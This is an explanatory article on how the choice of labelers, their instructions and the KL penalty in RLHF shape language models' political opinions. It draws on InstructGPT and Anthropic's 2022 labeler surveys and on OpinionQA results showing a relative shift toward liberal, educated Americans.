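# How the choice of labelers and their instructions shapes the opinions of language models

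## How labelers' judgments become a model's stance

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train the model on a vast amount of existing text. They then pay people to write and compare answers, and train the model further towards the answers these people prefer. OpenAI's researchers call these people labelers; others call them annotators, raters, reviewers, crowdworkers or tutors.

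Users ask chatbots about matters on which people disagree, such as abortion, taxes or immigration. A chatbot's stance is whether it argues for one side, lays out several, or declines to take a position. Labelers could shape that stance through judgments that reflect their own age, schooling, politics and nationality. They could also shape it by following the labeling guidelines, which are the company's written instructions on which answers to write or prefer. Outsiders find it hard to separate these two influences because the same company picks the labelers and writes the guidelines. The text the model was first trained on is also full of opinions, so a model's opinions may match its labelers' without coming from them.

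### From base model to chatbot

Before labelers work on it, a language model is a base model, which only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training, responded to the same words with two sentences that gave Bush's name and his dates in office.

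*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI carried out that later training for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the answers the company wanted, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to predict them word by word. This step used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). If a labeler writes an answer that favours one side, the model can pick up that stance by imitating it.

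Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeler ranked them. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 records, each showing which of two answers the labeler preferred. These records are called preference data. OpenAI collected them for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The kinds of answers that labelers tend to prefer get higher rewards.

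The last step gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The chatbot answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, rather than labelers, scored each answer. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this way, a small number of judgments affects everything the chatbot produces. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify three leaps: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled labelers to a wider population of users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they used came from a specific group, mostly the labelers and OpenAI's own researchers.

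Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the chatbot directly on the preference data, raising the probability of the answer the labeler preferred relative to the one the labeler rejected. This works because an answer's reward can be written in terms of how much more probable training has made that answer. Substituting this expression for the reward removes the need for a reward model, and in the ideal case the result is the same as with RLHF.

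Developers have since added other training methods. Lambert treats RLHF as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reports a trend towards AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, sometimes according to written principles. But an argument about the voting age has no checkable answer, so developers still need somebody's preferences or principles to train a chatbot on it. Lambert regards preference training as largely a matter of style, but the mathematics doesn't limit it to style.

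### What training does with a divided pool

A model's labeler pool is the group of people whose judgments go into its training. Suppose the labelers in one pool compare two answers to the question of whether to lower the voting age to 16. Answer A argues for lowering it, answer B argues against, and 60% of the labelers prefer A.

The reward model has to turn that split into numbers. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

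P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as the difference grows. The difference therefore equals the logarithm of the odds, which for the 60/40 pool is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The chatbot's training then pushes the reward up, with a brake. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain why it needs one. Suppose 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% the other. The first answer earns a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward and nothing else will give that answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, which is usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The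 penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers this comes down to multiplying the old odds by the pool's odds raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, then at β = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, just like the pool. At β = 0.1 the pool's odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

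| Share of pool preferring A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The low values of β are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which proves the two-answer result in general form, puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. As the rows for 45% and 55% show, if a recruiter replaced some supporters of A with supporters of B, changing one labeler in ten, the model would go from giving A 88% of the time to giving it 12% of the time, even if no labeler held an extreme view.

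The trained model's answers also depend on the starting model. Suppose the original text left the starting model with only a 20% probability of giving A, and the pool still prefers A by 60 to 40. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the trained model gives A just 27% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it gives A 94% of the time, because the majority's preference outweighs the starting model's bias. Xiao and colleagues stress the first kind of case, in which the penalty carries that bias into the finished chatbot.

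Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping a model's answers varied, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of variety. Both descriptions fit the formula, because any penalty leaves more variety than none, but at the usual β it leaves far less than the labelers had. Slocum and colleagues also grant that exaggerating the majority can be useful. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error, which a developer would want to remove. That reason doesn't apply to the voting age, where a labeler in the minority has not made an error.

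All these percentages rest on four simplifying assumptions. The first is that there are only two possible answers. The second is that the reward model reproduces the pool's split exactly, which would take many comparisons on this very question. Real data are sparse, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other questions. The third is that training runs to the optimum, though developers can stop early, as Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done. The fourth is that each labeler's vote is recorded separately in the training data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote first, which makes a 60/40 pool look unanimous and removes the minority view before β has any effect. The table therefore gives a direction and a rough sense of scale, not a forecast for a particular product, although the near-certain survey answers of one early OpenAI model look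 much like its right-hand columns.

### Adding a rule to stay neutral

Now suppose the labelers stay the same but the guidelines change. A new rule requires labelers to prefer the neutral answer on controversial topics, and a third answer, N, gives the arguments on both sides of the voting-age question. Eighty percent of the labelers follow the rule. The other 20% go by their own opinions, which split 60/40 as before, and rank N between the answer they like and the one they dislike.

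A now beats N only when a labeler both ignores the rule and favours A, which happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of comparisons. B beats N in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. By the Bradley-Terry formula the reward of A lies 1.99 below that of N, and the reward of B lies 2.44 below it. From a starting model that gives all three answers equal probability, training at β = 1 produces a chatbot that is neutral about 82% of the time, argues for A 11% of the time and for B 7%. (The comparisons between A and B imply a slightly different gap, 0.405 instead of 0.45, but the best fit to all three pairs also comes out at 82%.)

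Without the rule, a chatbot trained by the same method, using the same labelers with the same views on the voting age, would give a neutral answer only about a third of the time at β = 1. The difference is larger at β = 0.1, where the chatbot argues for A about 93% of the time without the rule and is practically always neutral with it.

If every pair of answers comes up equally often, N draws level with A once one labeler in eight follows the rule, far fewer than 80%, even though A still wins 52.5% of its direct contests with N. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when labelers differ, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives overall. N loses narrowly to A but beats B by more than A does, so their overall scores are equal. Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that Borda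 count can favour bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

A labeler who chooses the neutral answer because a rule requires it leaves the same record in the preference data as one who likes balanced answers. A chatbot's neutrality is therefore weak evidence that its developer had a neutrality rule.

Labelers' own views still affect the result wherever the guidelines leave something undefined, and the rule in this example leaves two things undefined. First, it covers "controversial topics" without listing them. The voting age may seem an obvious case, but labelers could well differ over whether the safety of vaccines or the result of an election is controversial. If only half the labelers think the rule applies to a question, and 80% of that half follow it, the neutral share at β = 1 falls from 82% to about 53%. Second, the rule doesn't define a neutral answer, which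 could be a refusal, a list of arguments with equal space for each side, or a summary of what most experts think. A labeler who supports voting at 16 may accept an answer as a plain statement of the evidence when an opponent would consider the same answer advocacy.

### Asking for an opinion, or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on how much detail a rule needs before labelers stop relying on their own views, though they studied hate speech rather than neutrality. They distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask for the labeler's own view and treat the results like a survey. Prescriptive instructions ask the labeler to apply one view spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not the labeler shares it.

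In one experiment, three randomly assigned groups of 20 people sorted the same 200 Twitter posts into hateful and not hateful. Members of the first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. The second group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group got the same question as the second with a short definition but no detailed guidelines, and agreed 72.5% of the time, no better than the group that gave personal opinions. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures for the three groups were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

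Labelers in the third group were given a rule, but they disagreed about as much as those given none, and on much the same posts. An instruction to "be neutral" with a one-line definition may well have the same result. By measuring agreement among labelers, the study shows that detailed guidelines can override personal views at the labeling stage. It did not train a chatbot on their answers, so the later stages remain untested. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines always have gaps and that biases can survive even explicit guidance.

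They think the better kind of instruction depends on the project's purpose. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should ask for opinions, while a social media company that has to enforce a policy should write the policy down. They criticize projects that never choose between the two, because their data neither record a range of beliefs nor apply a single one.

### What labelers are for

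Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, gives three reasons why a developer should care what labelers think, each of which leads to different hiring and guidelines. Under *extension*, labelers stand in for the developer, which has no time to judge every case, so a labeler who departs from what the developer would have said has made a mistake. Under *evidence*, labelers know something the developer does not, either a fact or what their community believes. Under *authority*, labelers are entitled to settle the question because of whom they represent, much like a small legislature, and the developer has reason to accept their judgment even when it disagrees.

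| Role of labelers | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Which answer best fits company policy? | As noise; check against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | As probable error; a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information; keep the percentages |
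| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | As legitimate; majority rule is a default that needs a moral defence |

Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because a company that screens out labelers for disagreeing with it should not present the views of those who remain as the public's. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. But the guidelines told labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. A labeler could have applied company policy, community standards or personal opinion. The resulting data would mix all three, which is the problem Röttger and colleagues describe.

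Coyne recommends authority for political controversies. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. It is awkward because the election has a known winner, and a representative pool of labelers could vote to have the chatbot withhold the answer. Coyne concedes that there is a fact of the matter but argues that the decision to refuse still calls for democratic input. Coyne also notes, in favor of extension, that companies have a reputation at stake in what their chatbots produce and that extension makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

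A company that recruited a perfectly representative sample of the public as labelers would also have to change its training method for the model to reflect their split in opinion. If the sample split 55 to 45 on the voting age, a model trained with the usual penalty at β = 0.1 would give the minority's answer 12% of the time. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two separately adjustable parts, one that holds the model near its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. At one particular setting, and with a starting model that leans neither way, the chatbot's answers match the labelers' proportions. In practice, the researchers got the best results between that setting and the standard one, because text quality began to fall as variety increased.

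## Two labeler pools that were described: OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2022

In spring 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing the people whose judgments it had used to train its model. Both companies surveyed their labelers on age, education and ethnicity, but neither published anything on their politics. The two pools came from different places and worked under different instructions. If models trained on their judgments ended up with similar opinions, the traits on which the pools differed would be less likely to explain those opinions.

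### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates first took a screening test, which Ouyang and colleagues describe. They flagged sensitive text, including political, toxic, sexual and violent material, and ranked model answers by quality. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

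The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, and made the final choice subjectively. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a clear selection effect. The effect could extend to politics without anyone intending it, since candidates lost points if they saw nothing sensitive in a political remark that the researchers had flagged.

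OpenAI later sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each), and 17% were American (about three). Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had one respondent each. By ethnicity, 52.6% called themselves Southeast Asian, 31.6% white, 15.8% Latinx, 10.5% Black and 5.3% East Asian. Some chose more than one category. The published list has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian. Almost three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 89% had a degree, including 37% with a master's.

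*Open Problems* reports this as OpenAI having worked with roughly 50% Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals. But the figure in the survey was only 44% of the people who replied, and about half the team did not reply.

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when comparing the same answers. OpenAI also recruited a second group from the same vendors, did not give them the screening test, and used none of their work for training. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. OpenAI then divided its training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted that fifth group's choices 69.6% of the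 time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT was not simply overfitted to its own labelers' preferences. That is fair for everyday tasks, but it has little bearing on politics, since two groups could agree on which summary of an article is better and still disagree about abortion. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment.

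On such rare topics, a handful of labelers could have a large effect on the model's answers. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one labeler each. It also trained InstructGPT with a weak penalty for diverging from the starting model (β = 0.02). Under the formula for two answers, if 40 labelers split 20 to 20 and the starting model favors neither answer, the trained model gives each answer half the time. If one labeler changes sides, it gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a team of 40 is small enough for chance differences in who was hired to matter.

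### What OpenAI told its labelers

OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user requested a one-sided political essay, a labeler following the training rule should have preferred the answer that delivered it, regardless of the labeler's own view of the cause. Ouyang and colleagues confirm that they let InstructGPT produce potentially harmful or dishonest text when a user asked for it.

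The published guidelines, which come from the final evaluations, treat politics mainly as a question of factual accuracy. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and replying that it's "not totally clear" counts as misleading. The guidelines also forbid biased language against particular groups but don't define bias.

OpenAI also told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT then sometimes claimed that a simple question had no one answer when it plainly did. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible, though they did not retrain the model without it to check. A rule about tone like this could also make a model look neutral on politics. The researchers also answered labelers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so the written guidelines were only part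 of what the labelers were told.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic assembled its pool in almost the opposite way to OpenAI, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic started with US workers who held the "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added people from Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training, counts the whole pool as US-based.

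Early in Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. The final datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 people made 80% of them, each made around 6,500 on average.

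Anthropic did not select labelers for agreement with its researchers. When the researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time, well below the 75% that OpenAI had used as a soft cutoff. In the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, possibly because a reward model learns the tendencies labelers share and averages out some of their individual quirks. Averaging would not remove a political lean that most of the labelers shared.

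Anthropic deliberately kept its instructions loose and mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. Labelers talked with the model about whatever they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, so that training could steer the model away from it. Anthropic's expanded instructions warned them not to reward invented facts or web links, and said the model should be polite and refuse highly inappropriate requests. This loose approach comes close to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive instructions, which collect labelers' own views. Anthropic's labelers therefore had more room than OpenAI's to bring their opinions into the data.

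Anthropic surveyed 28 "select" workers, who did the regular work, and 115 others, who mostly did occasional red-teaming.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, select | Anthropic, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Nationality or location | 44% Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% American | US-based | US-based |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| With a degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
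| Main basis for selection | Agreement with researchers, skill with sensitive topics | Quality and variety of writing | MTurk qualification |

Bai and colleagues also printed answers from their trained model next to InstructGPT's answers to some of the same prompts. To avoid picking flattering examples, they generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. One prompt was "Why are liberals so stupid?" InstructGPT began with "There is no one answer to this question" and then listed reasons why people might see liberals that way. Anthropic's model replied that it did not understand the question.

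Both replies fit the instructions better than they fit any demographic trait. OpenAI had put helpfulness first and rewarded hedging, while Anthropic had collected tens of thousands of comparisons aimed at avoiding harm. But the two companies started from different base models, so we can't conclude that the instructions made the difference. Anthropic's model also wasn't always reticent. When asked for its opinion on plastic straws, it called them "unnecessary and environmentally harmful" and recommended replacing them.

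### Traits the pools shared, and traits they didn't

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers found that it gave left-leaning answers to political orientation tests, as *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) recounts. These answers can't be safely attributed to the young graduates in OpenAI's survey, because it describes the labelers of InstructGPT, an earlier model. For Anthropic, the evaluations that Bai and colleagues list cover gender bias and sentiment towards races and religions, but not political opinions, and an answer about straws is not enough to place a model on the political spectrum.

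If a proper test had put both 2022 models left of centre, the labelers' nationality would be a poor general explanation, because most of OpenAI's respondents were not American and Anthropic's labelers worked in the United States. Nationality could still matter on particular questions, such as gun ownership, where the debate in the Philippines differs from the one in the United States. Youth would also seem a weak explanation, since three quarters of Anthropic's general workers were 35 or older.

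Education would be a better explanation, because most respondents in all three groups had a degree. But they also all worked in English for researchers at AI companies in San Francisco, and had all signed up for freelance work online. The models they trained had learned from largely overlapping internet text. Two pools are far too few to choose between these explanations. Neither company published its labelers' politics, so it is only an assumption that their pools leaned left. Graduates have leaned left in recent American elections, but that doesn't mean Bangladeshi graduates on Upwork do.

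*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared later base models with their chat versions in three families, which were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba; Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi; and Meta's Llama. The study used questions from a large US election survey to place the models on the same scale as American voters. More negative scores are more liberal, and strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on the 2022 questions. All three chat versions scored about −2.75. Qwen's chat version was 3.4 points to the left of its base model, Falcon's was 2.9 and Llama's was 1.0.

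Models from developers in three countries thus ended up with nearly the same opinions, which is further evidence against labelers' nationality as the main cause, unless all three developers hired labelers from the same countries. The result also shows that most of the shift in Qwen and Falcon happened after the base model was finished. Labelers do their work at this stage, but developers also apply guidelines, add ready-made instruction data and sometimes use other models' judgments, and any of these could have caused the shift.

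Llama fits the pattern less well. The study describes all three base models as near the centre, but a final score near −2.75 and a shift of 1.0 imply that Llama started at about −1.75, more than halfway to the strong Democrats. If so, much of the lean came before any labeler was involved. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report evidence for such an early origin in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the training data of open-source models and found that every dataset skewed left. The stances in the data also correlated strongly with the models' stances, and this was already true of most base models. Such a correlation is compatible with base models near the centre, because a model may follow its training text issue by issue and still average out as moderate on an American scale.

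### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through training on demonstrations and then on preference data. It found that the demonstrations quickly moved a model's stances to match the example answers, and that standard preference training changed them little afterwards. Preference training did reshape the model's values when the researchers built in a controlled gap between the values of the preferred and rejected answers. This agrees with the mathematics of RLHF, which can only amplify a preference present in the data.

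If this result carries over to 2022, OpenAI's labelers had more influence than Anthropic's, because they wrote thousands of demonstrations. Anthropic skipped that step. It gave its model a set of example conversations, using a method that Bai and colleagues compare to simple prompting, and relied on labelers' comparisons for the rest. The examples in a company's instruction data may therefore affect a model's stance more than the people who choose the better of two answers do, although public discussion of labelers is mostly about those people.

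*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) shows how strongly examples can affect a model's opinions. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic material. On the questions covered in training, agreement with the Democratic side was 0% after purely Republican examples, 51% after an even mixture and 98% after purely Democratic ones. Some models then went through two more stages of training. In certain sequences, models ended up in the same political category whether their last stage was entirely Republican or entirely Democratic, because the earlier stages still affected them. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a model's stance which data it was trained on last.

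The experiment shows that the content of the data can cause a model to take a stance. It leaves open whether two pools of ordinary labelers, who weren't chosen for their party, would produce data different enough to have the same effect.

The liberal lean persists in recent products. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through political role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

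### What developers disclose now

Repeating the 2022 comparison for these newer models would require knowing who their labelers were. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe its labelers only in general terms. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic stated that it worked with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. It listed the workers' tasks as choosing preferred outputs, rating outputs and probing for safety problems. *Decoding Alignment* found a similar statement for Claude 4 in 2025.

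Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) continues the practice. Its passage on crowd workers, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, covers their tasks, their pay and the workplace standards that the platforms must meet. It gives no headcount, nationalities, ages or levels of education. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers.

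OpenAI said in 2023 that it was working towards sharing aggregate demographics of its reviewers. But companies have generally become less open: Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to 40 out of 100 that year. Coyne writes that technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for choosing particular labelers and instructions. Without those reasons, readers could not tell from even a full demographic table whether a company wanted labelers to give their own opinions or apply its policy.

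## OpinionQA: which Americans the models agreed with

When a company doesn't publish its labelers' politics, researchers can still find out whose opinions the model's answers resemble, then ask whether those people resemble the labelers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried this with American opinion in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, race, privacy, family life and trust in science. Pew records its respondents' age, income, education, religion and politics, so the researchers could calculate how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

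The researchers put the same questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had been trained further to better match what people want.

### How the score works

A single prompt can show how a language model's answers to a question divide, without the thousands of interviews a pollster needs, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Santurkar and colleagues showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. They left out the "refused" option and compared refusals separately.

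To compare a model with a group, they numbered the options in order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", and used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting everybody by one option counts as 1. A model that answers "a fair amount" when everyone in a group chose "a great deal" is therefore closer to the group than a model that answers "not at all". With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1:

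alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four options and the model always picks the first. To match the model, 30% of people would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that gave each option 25% would have a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. So a model that spreads its answers evenly can score higher than one that always gives the public's most common answer. A model's representativeness for a group is its average alignment with that group over all the questions.

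### A relative move towards liberals

The table compares davinci, OpenAI's largest base model in the study, with text-davinci-003, the most recent of its models trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
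| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

Alignment fell from davinci to text-davinci-003 for every group in the study. Davinci's lowest score, 0.752 with Orthodox Christians, is higher than text-davinci-003's highest, 0.721 with liberals. Alignment fell less for liberals, graduates and the well-off than for everyone else, so the later model moved towards them only in relative terms.

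The differences between groups are also modest. Text-davinci-003 scores 0.060 higher with liberals than with the very conservative. On a four-option question, that is equivalent to 18% of a group's answers being one option further from the model's. But all nine models were further from the general population than any of the 60 groups was. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

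Alignment with liberals exceeded alignment with the very conservative by 0.002 in OpenAI's davinci, 0.018 in text-davinci-001, 0.033 in text-davinci-002 and 0.060 in text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues list the 001 and 002 models as trained on demonstrations that people wrote. If that is right, about half of the final gap appeared without any reinforcement learning, which would fit the finding in *Value Drifts* that demonstrations account for much of the change in a model's opinions. But OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, so some of the difference could come from the base model.

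### Collapse to the most common answer

Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%. People's answers are more divided than that, even among members of a single party answering questions about gun rights. The researchers asked whether the model was unlike every group or always gave some group's most common answer, its modal opinion. To test this, they sharpened each group's distribution so that nearly all of it was on the most popular option, then compared the model with the sharpened version. In the four-option example above, the 40/30/20/10 split would become 100/0/0/0, and the alignment of a model that always picks the first option would rise from 0.67 to a perfect 1.

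On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability of more than 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of the groups it resembles. The model no longer reflected the disagreements among Democrats, but a study that looked only at the most common answers would still have judged it highly representative of them.

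The collapse helps explain why alignment fell for every group. A model that always gives the same answer scores lower with any divided group, even one whose majority it sides with. The collapse also limits what the model's answers can reveal about its labelers. Standard preference training exaggerates majorities, so a near-certain answer could come from labelers who split 55 to 45 or from labelers who all agreed.

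### Religion and old age

The liberal lean did not extend to religion, where both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives. To measure how consistent each model was across topics, the researchers found the group it matched best overall, then calculated the share of topics on which it also matched that group best. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, barely above davinci's 0.562. Text-davinci-003 matched educated Americans more consistently across topics than it matched liberals.

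All nine models also matched people aged 65 and over poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labelers found almost nobody of that age. But the labelers are a poor explanation for the gap between older and younger people, because it was widest before they did any work. Davinci scored 0.770 with people aged 65 and over and 0.795 with those under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700. Shuffling the answer options widened the later model's gap (0.673 against 0.690), but it was still smaller than davinci's.

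### From the model back to the labelers

The opinions of text-davinci-003 were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models line up with the young graduates in the InstructGPT labeler survey. In a footnote, they add that they can't claim to have recovered the labelers' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed which data and workers it used for the models it sells.

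The labelers also resemble these Americans only in part. They were similarly young and educated, but freelancers on Upwork, many of them in the Philippines and Bangladesh, are unlikely to have household incomes above $100,000. The models may have moved towards high earners because Americans with degrees tend to earn more, so a single shift towards educated opinion would show up in several rows of the table. OpinionQA also compares models only with Americans. Nobody knows how a graduate in Dhaka would have answered Pew's questions, and if a model reproduced that graduate's views exactly, OpinionQA would still match it to the nearest group of Americans.

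AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, shifted in the same direction as OpenAI's, but by about half as much. It scored 0.788 with liberals, against 0.786 for the earlier j1-grande, and 0.778 with the very conservative, down from 0.805. Moderates were still its closest ideological group and people earning under $30,000 its closest income group, which is why Santurkar and colleagues describe it as behaving like a base model. Human feedback therefore doesn't shift every model equally, but the comparison can't show whether labelers, instructions or example data made the difference. The researchers also suspect that j1-grande may already have had some instruction training, in which case the comparison misses part of the shift.

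Telling a model which group to imitate did not remove the skew. The researchers told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, tried three ways of giving that instruction and kept the best result. Most models then matched every group a little better. But text-davinci-003 still matched liberals better when imitating them (0.773) than it matched conservatives when imitating them (0.748).

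### Does the test measure opinions at all?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that many such results come from the test. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. Every model favored the option labeled A, whatever it stood for. Reversing the options in the question about sex could change the share of women in GPT-2's answers from far too high to far too low.

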